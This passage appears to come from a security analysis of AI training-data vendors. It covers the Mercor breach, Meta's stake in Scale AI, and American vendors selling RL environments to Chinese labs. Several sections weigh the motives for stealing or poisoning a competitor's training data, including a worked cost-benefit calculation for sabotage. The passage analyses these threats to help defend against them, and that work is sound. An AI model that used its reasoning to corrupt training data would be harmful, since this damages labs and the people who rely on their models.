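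Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include messages from Slack (Mercor's internal chat system), records of internal support requests, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had obtained real data, but they cannot establish how much. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, describes the group's claim as hundreds of gigabytes rather than four terabytes.

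Even if four terabytes is right, the figure is a poor measure of how much the labs lost. It is a better guide to the harm to workers, because video interviews and identity documents make up nearly three-quarters of the total in the attackers' own breakdown. None of the categories the attackers list is customers' training data, though some of that data may be in the user database or the Slack messages. A document that sets out a lab's whole training plan could take up less space than one second of video.

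No published account of the breach reports tampering with training data. The attackers altered two pieces of software, Trivy and LiteLLM, to steal credentials, and they reportedly copied files at Mercor. The lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that the data was untouched, because Mercor has not published its investigators' findings and subtle changes would be hard to spot. The motive also suggests that nobody altered the data, since an extortionist or a reseller gets paid for a copy and gains nothing from a worse model. The main exception would be a criminal who threatens to corrupt a vendor's data, or claims to have done so already, and demands money to stop or to reveal what changed. Such a criminal would not need to tamper with anything, because the lab would have to take the claim seriously until it had checked.

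### Customers and workers respond

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days. By 3 or 4 April the press was reporting that the pause was indefinite, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Meta reportedly worried that the thieves had learned how it trains its models, including how it selects data and what it tells annotators to do.

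OpenAI investigated the breach but did not pause its projects. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure in the first days, although one passage in The Next Web's coverage lists it among the companies investigating. Google was also reportedly assessing what it might have lost.

It is unclear from these reactions what the thieves took. Meta may have paused because it had more material at Mercor than OpenAI did, or because it could replace Mercor more easily, since it part-owned Scale AI. A customer with other suppliers can also pause as a precaution with little disruption. OpenAI may have carried on because it found that little had leaked, or because it needed the data.

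On 1 April, Lisa Gill of Hawaii sued over the breach on behalf of more than 40,000 people whose names and Social Security numbers it may have exposed. Contractors had filed five suits by mid-April, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, and there were at least seven by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor said that it complied with the law and strongly disputed what it called "speculative claims".

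If the allegation about screenshots is correct, it also matters to the labs, because a contractor's screen during working hours would often show the task and instructions, and sometimes the model's answer. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Such monitoring helps a vendor catch cheating, but it also creates another copy of the client's confidential work, possibly in a system that nobody thinks of as holding training data.

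### What a $1 million price means

Lapsus$ put the data up for auction. Kannegieter reports an alleged price of $1 million for non-exclusive use, so other buyers could also get a copy. He compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. On those figures, the price equals about 16 hours of contractors' pay, or less than 0.2 per cent of their annual pay.

Copying expert work is much cheaper than commissioning it. If the archive holds finished work from a substantial share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would get that work for a small fraction of what it cost to produce.

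The conclusion depends largely on that "if". Kannegieter himself says it is unclear how much annotated data the thieves took, as opposed to information about the experts or routine business records. Suppose the archive contains 1 per cent of a year's work, which would have cost about $5.5 million in pay, and a buyer can use a fifth of it. The buyer would get about $1.1 million of work for $1 million, which is a poor deal given the legal risk and the effort of sorting through the files.

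A fifth may be too high. Vendors write many tasks to fix a particular model's weaknesses, and another lab's model may already do those tasks well or be unable to do them at all. But contractors' pay doesn't measure what a lab's methods are worth. A short document explaining why Meta chose one kind of data over another might save a competitor months of experiments.

The $1 million is also only the reported asking price, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid it. A low price could mean that Lapsus$ doubted the value of the files, wanted a quick sale, or did not know what AI labs spend on data. Buyers of stolen goods will also pay less because they cannot easily inspect the goods first or get their money back. Nor can a thief charge the premium that labs pay for exclusivity, because the buyer cannot check that the thief deleted their own copy.

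### Buyers who never attack anyone

Because stolen data can be sold, the people who steal a lab's secrets need not be the ones who want to use them. A rival lab or a state may have a strong motive but no working password, or may not want to risk discovery. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ had the skill and a way in, but apparently had no use for the training data themselves. Once the data is for sale, a buyer needs only money and a way to contact the seller.

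The victim will usually see only the criminals. Mercor could search its records for signs of an intruder, but could not learn from them who later bought a copy of the stolen data. An intelligence service could therefore obtain a lab's instructions while everybody treats the incident as ordinary extortion. If the buyer paid for the theft in advance, the buyer could fairly be called an attacker too. Someone who buys the data at an open auction did not cause the breach, though the harm to the lab may be just as great.

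Kannegieter expects that labs trying to catch up with the leaders, especially in China, "will surely try" to get the Mercor data. His main evidence is Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained models on Claude's answers on a large scale without permission. If the allegation is true, these labs were willing to use a competitor's work, but that doesn't show that any of them bought stolen files, and nobody has publicly reported such a purchase. A Chinese lab may also have less risky options, since US vendors, reportedly including Mercor, have sold training data to Chinese labs.

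An American lab would have more to lose, because knowingly buying stolen trade secrets is a crime in the United States and researchers move between labs often enough that the purchase might become known. A middleman could reduce the risk by selling the material as ordinary data, and the lab might then not know it was stolen.

Criminals can also sell the access they steal. The Cyber Safety Review Board described a market in working logins, which lets one group break in with passwords that another group stole. Credentials stolen by TeamPCP may already have helped a state in this way. At the end of March 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. Google and another security company attributed the attack to a suspected North Korean group. Hartman notes that the credential was of a type that TeamPCP collected, and that the attack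 came soon after stolen credentials had circulated on a criminal forum with about 300,000 users. However, investigators had not established where the credential came from.

### The report about Anthropic's Mythos model

One report suggests that outsiders used information from the Mercor breach within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to only about 40 companies because the model is good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord group had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

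Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group got access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

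Anthropic has supported only part of this account. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", but did not mention Mercor or say what kind of vendor was involved. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The link to Mercor therefore comes only from Bloomberg's reporting. That reporting is enough to take the link seriously, but it does not establish how much the Mercor information helped, since a contractor might have worked out Anthropic's naming habits anyway.

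If Bloomberg is right, the useful part of the stolen data was a minor detail about how Anthropic names things, not a rubric or an example answer. A lab reviewing a breach would probably rank such a detail among its least important losses. The group gained access to the model but not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off that access.

### What the breach cost Mercor

Mercor's clearest commercial loss was its customer Meta. By July, the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) attributed that loss to the breach. Mercor also had to pay for the investigation and defend the lawsuits. There is no public account of whether it paid Lapsus$.

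Mercor's valuation doubled after the breach, having been about $10 billion since October 2025. In November 2026 investors including Nvidia and the venture capital firm Benchmark valued it at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its annualised revenue was reportedly about $1 billion around the time of the breach, and Foody claimed in November that it had reached $3 billion. He also said that the number of customers had more than doubled in a year and that growth had sped up over the previous six months, a period that began after the breach.

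Most of these figures come from the company itself, and Mercor might have grown faster without the breach. Still, its valuation doubled within eight months of the theft, even though it lost a major customer and faced at least seven class actions. Demand for expert data was rising quickly, and a lab in the middle of a project cannot easily move thousands of trained workers to another supplier.

Much of the harm from such a breach falls on workers and labs rather than the vendor's owners. Workers cannot replace their faces or easily change their Social Security numbers, and a lab cannot take back methods that a competitor has learned. If customers and investors stay, the vendor has less financial reason to spend on security than the total harm would justify. Labs could change that through their contracts. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended in 2023 that companies require outsourcing firms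 to meet security standards similar to their own.

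## Rival labs: Meta's stake in Scale AI

A rival lab trains models itself, so it could act on a competitor's plans as soon as it saw them, whereas the criminals who claimed the Mercor theft had to find a buyer who could use the files. The lab may not need to break in if it can buy part of the vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, then the best-known annotation vendor, whose other customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Within days, several of them were reportedly moving to reduce or end their work with Scale.

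### The deal

Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale at a valuation of more than $29 billion, about double the previous one. According to Fortune (2025), Scale said it would remain independent but do substantially more business with Meta. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to join Meta's effort to build "superintelligence" but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

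Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. Only a few of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to follow Wang to Meta. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likens the terms to those of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. In those deals, a large company hired a start-up's leading people without buying all of it.

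Meta probably wanted Wang and a reliable supply of data. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed in April, and it was trying to catch up. It would be strange to pay this much to spy on competitors, since Google's planned spending at Scale for the year was only about 1.4 per cent of what Meta paid. Buying the stake publicly also gave every competitor a reason to take its work elsewhere, so a lab that wanted to watch its rivals through a vendor would do better to keep its interest secret.

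### How Scale's customers reacted

Google was Scale's largest customer. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reports that Google planned to cut ties, citing five people familiar with the matter. One source said Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. It had spent about $150 million in 2024, roughly 17 per cent of Scale's $870 million revenue. In the week of the deal, Google talked to several of Scale's competitors about moving the work. Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said xAI was looking to leave. Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and xAI did not respond.

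OpenAI's position was less clear. According to Reuters' sources, it had decided to cut back its work with Scale several months before the deal, so the deal cannot have caused that reduction. It also spent far less at Scale than Google did. The day after Meta and Scale announced the deal, OpenAI's finance chief said the company would go on working with Scale as one of its many vendors. Days later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was phasing Scale out. That September, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025) again listed OpenAI among the customers reported to have phased Scale out, and added that OpenAI had turned to Mercor for more specialised data. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI kept Scale as a vendor while sending it less and less work.

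Reuters reported that Meta's competitors worried Scale could expose their research priorities and road maps. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototypes of unreleased products for its workers to label or test.

Their departure is only weak evidence that this was likely to happen, because a lab that can leave easily will do so over a small risk. Two of Reuters' sources said the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google leave quickly, and Google had been spreading its orders across more suppliers for over a year.

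Scale's competitors naturally described the risk as large. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, said that neutrality was now "essential". Handshake's chief executive said that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue from customers leaving Scale. But Labelbox's own neutrality was unclear, since Google had invested in it in 2019 and taken a board seat. Before its 2025 investment in Scale, Meta had bought a much smaller stake in May 2024, and Google had still planned to raise its spending on Scale the following year. Customers apparently tolerated a competitor as a minor investor, but not as the owner of nearly half the company and the employer of its founder.

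### Scale's assurances and its position in 2026

Scale's spokesperson told Reuters that its business remained strong and that it was committed to protecting customer data. Droege went further in an interview on 2 July, saying of Meta, "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," according to Tech Edition's *Meta's investment doesn't change Scale AI's priorities, says new CEO* (2025). He said that Scale would support Meta, a customer since 2019, like any other customer, and that this was "the extent of the relationship". That understated the relationship, because Meta also owned 49 per cent of Scale and employed one of its directors.

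Two weeks after Droege's interview, Scale cut about 14 per cent of its staff. Gülen (2025), in *Scale AI cuts 14% after Meta poaches CEO*, links the cuts to the loss of major clients, while Scale blamed overhiring and changes in the market. In September Droege told an Axios conference that Scale was moving beyond labelling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025).

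The company continued in that direction in 2026. In July, Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, would become chief executive. The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* reported that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale still sells to labs, though. In its July announcement, it claimed that its data supports model development at "many of the major frontier labs". In December, deSouza spoke of deepening that work (Scale AI, *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer*, 2026).

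The July announcement names BP and the Mayo Clinic as new customers but no lab, so it does not show whether Google, Microsoft, xAI or OpenAI came back. Meta itself would count as a frontier lab. The link with Meta has lasted, and in December *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) still called the company "Meta-backed".

### Ownership, control, access and misuse

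Much of the alarm about the deal conflated Meta's partial ownership of Scale with three other possibilities: that Meta had some control over Scale's decisions, that someone at Meta had access to information about Scale's customers, and that Meta misused that information. Each step, starting with ownership, makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it.

Meta's stake gives it a share in Scale's value but carries no votes, so Meta cannot use it to choose directors or overrule management.

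Meta could still influence Scale in other ways. The July 2026 announcement calls Wang "Founder and Chairman of the Board", a more senior position than the seat he reportedly kept in 2025. Scale's board appointed deSouza as the new chief executive, so Wang, who had left to run Meta's AI work, presumably had a say in the choice. Directors have a legal duty to act for the company they direct, which limits what Wang may do for Meta but does not remove the conflict of interest. The customers' departure may also have strengthened Meta's influence, because if Google's orders disappear and Meta's grow, Scale depends more on Meta and has more reason to please it.

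Scale's other customers care most about Meta's access to information, which is also what the public knows least about. EMARKETER's *Meta's Scale AI investment pushes Google to walk away* suggests that Meta may have gained insight into Scale's full customer base by hiring Wang. This speculation is reasonable, because a chief executive would normally know what his largest customers were buying and how quickly their orders were growing, though probably not the contents of individual rubrics. What Wang remembered would have lost value within months as labs changed their plans, but he can get new information through his board seat for as long as he holds it.

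In their coverage of the deal, Reuters, Fortune and Axios describe no case in which Meta read or used a competitor's data. Reuters' sources feared such exposure but did not claim it had happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because such misuse would be very hard to detect from outside. For example, a Meta executive might start a spreadsheet project three months early because he recalls that Google was ordering a lot of spreadsheet tasks. He would not need to copy a file, and Google could not tell this from coincidence, since labs often work on the same problems at the same time.

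Meta's stake alone did not compromise Scale, because owning shares does not give access to client projects. If Scale had given Meta's engineers a login to Google's projects without Google's agreement, it would have been compromised, even though the share purchase was lawful and even if every contract permitted the access. The same test applies to any other owner, including a state.

Wang's position is harder to judge. Google had accepted that he would know about its orders as Scale's chief executive, but not that he would take that knowledge to Meta. Remembering it should not count as a compromise, any more than it does for a project manager who changes vendors. Using a specific plan that he was bound to keep secret would be theft, even if he took no documents. From Google's point of view, his seat on Scale's board would compromise the company only if directors received papers describing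 Google's orders, and not just Scale's accounts.

Scale had left Google manuals open to anyone with a link, so Meta would not have needed a stake in Scale to read them.

### Why a rival lab might steal but not tamper

A rival lab that did have access could copy what it found or corrupt what the vendor delivered. Copying looks far more attractive.

Stolen knowledge is useful immediately. A lab that learns which kinds of task improved a competitor's coding model can order similar tasks the next day. Tampering doesn't improve the attacker's own model, so it helps the attacker only if the altered data passes the vendor's checks and the customer's tests, damages the finished model, and thereby moves users or investors to the attacker. Even then, if Meta spoiled a Google model, other labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would share the benefit without having taken the risk.

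The legal risks also differ, because stealing trade secrets is a crime, while a lab can lawfully learn a good deal about its competitors, particularly by hiring their staff. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its engineers to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that she distinguished asking a new hire about past work from encouraging theft.

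The ruling leaves open whether any secrets moved between the companies, but it suggests that a lab can get quite close to a competitor's secrets without being liable, as long as it doesn't ask anyone to take them. Sabotage has no comparable grey area, because no lab could justify in court paying someone to put false answers into a competitor's training data.

Sabotage also needs more people than theft. Someone has to design data that will survive inspection, someone has to get it into the vendor's deliveries, and a senior person probably has to approve the plan. Researchers often move between labs, so within a year or two one of these people may well be working for the victim. A theft can involve one employee and one file, and the people who later benefit may not know where the idea came from.

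A lab that corrupts a competitor's data also risks retaliation. The leading labs buy from many of the same vendors, so the attack would show the competitor how to do the same in return. Meta has a further reason to hold back because it owns part of Scale. If customers discovered that Meta had tampered with data there, they would stop buying from Scale, and Meta would lose much of the value of its $14.3 billion investment.

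These reasons count against deliberate poisoning more than against milder kinds of harm. A vendor that favours its owner might assign its best experts to the owner's projects and tired or inexperienced ones to a competitor's. The competitor's data would get worse without anyone altering an answer. This would be close to tampering if the vendor did it to weaken the competitor's model, but ordinary business if it did it because the owner paid more, and the competitor would have trouble telling which it was. A lab that suspects it is being given worse annotators can leave the vendor or have a second one regrade a sample.

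### The stakes of a race

The best objection to this argument is that these deterrents are ordinary commercial ones, and the leading labs may not see their competition that way. Some people in the field expect that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will gain a very large and lasting advantage. A lab that believed this might accept almost any fine to slow a competitor down. Its leaders might also sincerely believe that the competitor would build something dangerous, and see sabotage as a duty.

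An example with invented figures shows how the calculation could change. Suppose a lab values winning at $1 trillion and believes that corrupting a rival's data would raise its own chance of winning by one percentage point, which makes the sabotage worth $10 billion to it. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost it $25 billion in damages and lost business, the expected cost is $5 billion. The lab would then expect a net gain of $5 billion from the sabotage.

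The result depends heavily on the one percentage point, which seems generous. A lab that spreads its orders across several vendors and tests the data before a large training run would probably find serious damage and lose a few weeks. Delaying one lab also improves the saboteur's own chances less when there are several strong competitors. At a fifth of a percentage point, the sabotage would be worth $2 billion, less than its expected cost.

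A lab that believes the stakes are very high also has more to gain from theft, since a stolen method improves its position against every competitor. Getting caught would hurt it more too, because in the middle of a race it could lose researchers, customers and government support when it needed them most. The $25 billion figure may therefore be too low.

The objection therefore means that legal and commercial deterrents cannot rule out sabotage by a rival lab, though it doesn't make sabotage the natural choice. It is strongest where there are only two serious competitors, the weaker one is about to lose, and no court can easily punish it. Leading American labs fit that description poorly, because they operate under the same courts and each have several competitors. An employee who believed in the stakes could also act alone, without a company decision, and would have fewer witnesses to worry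 about.

### Scale's suit against Mercor

Vendors also compete with each other, and they can want each other's files for reasons that have little to do with training models. On 3 September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling in federal court in San Francisco. Ling, formerly Scale's head of engagement management, had joined Mercor the month before, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

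Scale alleged that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. According to Claims Journal's account of the complaint, Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Foody, and approached one of Scale's large customers on Mercor's behalf, both allegedly while he still worked at Scale. Many of the documents allegedly concerned that customer, which Scale did not name.

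Surya Midha, a Mercor co-founder, said that Mercor had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. He said that Ling had told the company about old documents in a personal drive, but that Mercor had never opened them and had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy them.

The outcome of Scale's lawsuit against Mercor is uncertain. Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists coverage from September 2025 only and records no judgment or settlement. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction in what may be the same case. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) describes a dispute between two companies that supply data labelling to AI companies. The defendant allegedly obtained confidential information when it interviewed and later hired one of the plaintiff's employees,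 and the judge barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying that information. These facts fit Scale's complaint, but the published summary names neither company. Even if the case is the same, a preliminary injunction only preserves the situation until the court makes a final ruling on whether anyone stole anything.

If Scale's allegations are true, Scale was a victim, but the unnamed customer may not have been. Mercor would have wanted the documents to win that customer's business, perhaps by offering it a better service. The customer would be harmed if the documents revealed its plans and Mercor used them to help a competing lab, or if the copies leaked from the personal drive.

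A competing vendor might have a better reason to tamper than a competing lab. A lab that poisons data needs the damage to stay hidden until the model is finished. A vendor trying to take a competitor's contract would want the customer to find the bad data quickly and blame the competitor. Crude errors would be enough, and access would not be hard to get because many annotators work for more than one vendor. Nothing in Scale's reported allegations against Mercor suggests that Mercor did this. Still, a lab that suddenly receives a batch of obviously bad work should check which accounts produced it before dropping the vendor.

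## Vendors that sell to rival labs and rival countries

A lab's knowledge can also reach a competitor through a vendor's ordinary sales. Annotation vendors make more money if they can sell the same work twice, and many of their customers compete with each other. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs were spending about $500 million a year with American data companies, several of which also work for OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government.

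### How a sale carries knowledge from one lab to another

A vendor can sell the same RL environment to two labs. ChinaTalk relays reports that Chinese labs buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because they know those products are good.

Knowing which environments work is valuable because many are bad, and a lab may find out only after its model has attempted the tasks many times. ChinaTalk cites a study in which such attempts took up more than 70 per cent of the time spent on reinforcement learning. These attempts also need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack even more than computing power. A Chinese lab therefore gains a good deal by learning which environments an American lab has found to work, though it gains less if its own model is too weak to solve the same tasks.

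Even if a contract forbids a vendor from reselling an environment, the vendor can use its experience to build a similar one. Vendors advertise this experience. ChinaTalk quotes Surge's website, which offers environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

The vendor's staff can also give advice. Suppose a saleswoman tells a Chinese lab that long spreadsheet tasks have worked better than short ones. The lab may save weeks of experiments, even though she hands over no file. If she adds that Anthropic has just ordered a thousand of the long tasks, she also reveals Anthropic's training priorities. Chinese labs that ask for the same products as Anthropic must have learned what Anthropic bought. A vendor's sales staff are an obvious possible source, though no public evidence shows who told the labs.

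### Why exclusivity costs four or five times more

Labs reportedly pay four to five times more for an exclusive product, probably because a vendor that has built an environment can sell more copies at almost no extra cost. Imitation websites, for example, sell for about $20,000 each. A vendor that expects five buyers for one of them would earn $100,000, so it would lose money by promising the site to a single lab for less than five times the ordinary price. If this is right, the multiple depends mainly on how many other buyers the vendor expects, and is only a rough guide to how much a resale would hurt the lab.

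Environments also lose value quickly because, as models improve, a lab can ask a strong model to produce the example slides, or even the practice environment, that it would once have bought. ChinaTalk argues that this gives vendors a reason to sell each product to as many customers as possible before it becomes worthless. Six months of exclusivity might therefore serve a lab nearly as well as permanent exclusivity, and should cost less.

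The lab cannot easily check that the vendor keeps its promise not to resell. A secret resale would be almost pure profit, and neither the vendor nor the second buyer would want to reveal it. The main deterrent is the risk of losing the first customer's future orders. Mercor, which gets nearly all its revenue from AI developers, would be foolish to risk a large American account for one extra sale. A small vendor short of money might decide the sale was worth the risk.

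### Buying an environment and distilling a model

Distillation also lets a lab benefit from a competitor's work. The lab asks a stronger model for, say, several thousand slide decks and trains its own model to imitate them. An RL environment, by contrast, supplies no finished decks, and the lab has to pay for the computing its own model uses to attempt the task.

Distillation is much cheaper and takes much less computing. ChinaTalk argues that reinforcement learning may still matter more, because it comes later in training and produces the last and hardest improvements. Its evidence is mixed. The French model Mistral Large 4 gained mostly from reinforcement learning, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from the earlier stage, in which models learn by imitation. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese labs may get more out of the earlier stage because they distil more. The effects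 of the two methods also overlap, since a stronger model makes good slides partly because its developer paid for slide environments, and distilling from that model can pass on the skill.

The biggest difference for the victim is who supplies the material. Distillation takes it from the lab's own model, usually against the lab's terms of use, and the lab can look for suspicious accounts and close them. With an environment, a vendor chooses to sell it, and the American lab that bought it first may never hear of the second sale. iTnews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* reports a US allegation of distillation "at an industrial scale", which does not implicate the vendors even if it is true.

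### What Forbes reported in August 2026

The Forbes report, by Anna Tong, named Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as American vendors with Chinese customers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition, lists Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. Some of the contracts were for off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor makes once and can sell to any number of customers.

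*The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk based on the same report, describes how American sales teams at a machine learning conference in Seoul met Chinese labs that had lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent wanted data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Such requests also expose the buyer's plans, since American vendors now know something about what Tencent intends to train.

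The $500 million figure is a second-hand estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives would know what their own companies spend but would presumably have to guess what the other four spend. The figure also covers all data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. Later articles have repeated the figure without adding evidence, and one in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gave it as "over" $500 million instead of "about" $500 million.

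The figures for individual vendors are firmer but incomplete. Mercor got about 2 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from Chinese labs. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million. If slightly more than half of that came in the second quarter, its Chinese sales that quarter were $6-7 million, a rate of roughly $25 million a year. AfterQuery is much smaller but gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half its revenue.

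Together these two account for about $75 million of the $500 million, so the other $425 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and the smaller vendors. This is possible, since Surge alone took in $1.2 billion in 2024, but the published summaries of the Forbes report give no Chinese revenue for Surge or Turing. The true total could easily be much lower than the estimate.

A ChinaTalk investigation published in November linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs: the four that Forbes named, plus Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the evidence varied by company and does not establish that all nine sold RL environments. The evidence is strongest for Mercor. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and someone at a Chinese lab said that the lab buys from Mercor. Forbes had already described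 messages suggesting purchases by an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what the employee bought.

The best-known claim about Surge comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in January 2026 that it believed Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. It also believed that the environments had done much to improve the labs' models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. An outside analyst can notice that a model has become better at making spreadsheets, but cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from one supplier.

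Mercor has published a better measure of what such data can do. In a guide dated 1 September, which EconoTimes summarises, Mercor said it had used 1,928 expert-written tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model went from solving 16.11 per cent at the first attempt to solving 27.29 per cent. The guide mentions no purchase by Alibaba, and Mercor would not have needed one, because anyone can download many of the Qwen models. The result is Mercor's own and serves as an advertisement, but if it is right, about two thousand tasks can considerably improve a strong Chinese model at the kind of work they cover.

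### The December dispute over Mercor

In early December 2026, founders of two competing vendors, micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, an article by Куликова based on another Forbes report, describes the accusation as selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He denied that Mercor had helped anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

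His figure and the 2 per cent that Forbes had reported in August could both be right, because Mercor had grown so much in between. Foody claimed monthly sales of $250 million that autumn. One per cent of that is $2.5 million a month, or $7.5 million a quarter, slightly more than 2 per cent of the second quarter's revenue. The Chinese share could therefore have halved while Chinese customers spent as much as before.

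The accusers had reasons to attack Mercor, since their companies, Scale and micro1, both compete with it. Scale had sued Mercor over trade secrets the year before, and had lost customers, some of them to Mercor, after selling a large stake to Meta. Mercor had also tried to hire away micro1's staff in February 2026. Forbes saw messages in which a Mercor representative offered signing bonuses of $500,000, $1 million and sometimes $2 million. These motives don't make the accusation false, and Scale has shown some consistency on the issue. It walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Roko's Basilisk.

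The accusation and the denial, as reported, were partly about different things. Helping to copy a model suggests distillation, and a vendor could honestly deny any part in that and still have sold Alibaba an environment very similar to one it had built for OpenAI. The most serious version of the charge is that Mercor gave a Chinese lab files it had made exclusively for an American one. A contract and copies of the files each lab received could prove this, but nobody has published them.

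### Who is wronged if no contract is broken?

Suppose OpenAI buys an accounting environment at the ordinary price, knowing that the vendor sells it to anyone, and Tencent buys the same environment a month later. OpenAI may regret its choice, but nobody has wronged it, because it accepted the risk of resale when it chose the cheaper product. A literal reading of the definition would still count the vendor as compromised, since Tencent can now use the vendor's output against OpenAI's interests, so that reading is too broad.

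If OpenAI had paid for exclusivity, the vendor's sale to Tencent would be theft, and the vendor itself would be the threat actor. Tencent might be an innocent buyer, unaware of the promise.

A vendor that reuses what it learned is harder to judge. For example, OpenAI's researchers and the vendor's accountants might spend three months arguing about how to grade an audit. The vendor might then apply their conclusions in a new rubric, written from scratch, and sell it to everyone in a standard package. Roko's Basilisk describes vendors doing something close to this, using the methods they developed on custom projects for American labs to make datasets for several buyers.

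Whether the vendor has stolen from OpenAI depends on where the conclusions came from. If OpenAI's researchers had spent heavily to learn that rewarding partial answers made their model worse, and told the vendor in confidence, then using that finding for Tencent would be theft. This would be true even if the contract didn't forbid it, because OpenAI never agreed to share the finding. If the accountants worked out the same point from professional experience, it belongs to them as much as any other skill. In a real project the two kinds of knowledge would be thoroughly mixed, and the vendor would usually decide which was which.

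Many contractors do not know which lab they are working for, and some might refuse to write tasks for a Chinese company if they knew.

The loudest complaints about these sales come from American politicians. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objecting to companies that "package up our best human expertise" and sell it to firms tied to the Chinese military. He may be right that this harms the United States, but it counts as a compromise of the vendor only if it also wrongs a customer.

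The US government is sometimes such a customer. Surge has had small contracts with the Army and the Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a federal contract in July 2026, as 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) notes. These agencies would have grounds to complain of compromise if a Chinese customer could see or influence their work. None of the reports about the trade alleges this.

### The case for the trade and the case against it

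The vendors have said very little in their own defence. Mercor declined to comment to Forbes in August, and Surge and AfterQuery said they do not disclose customers. There is still a case for the sales. They are lawful, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips but hardly restricts exports of training data. A dataset made for general sale is the vendor's own product, separate from the work it does for OpenAI or Anthropic. For Mercor, at least, revenue from these sales is small.

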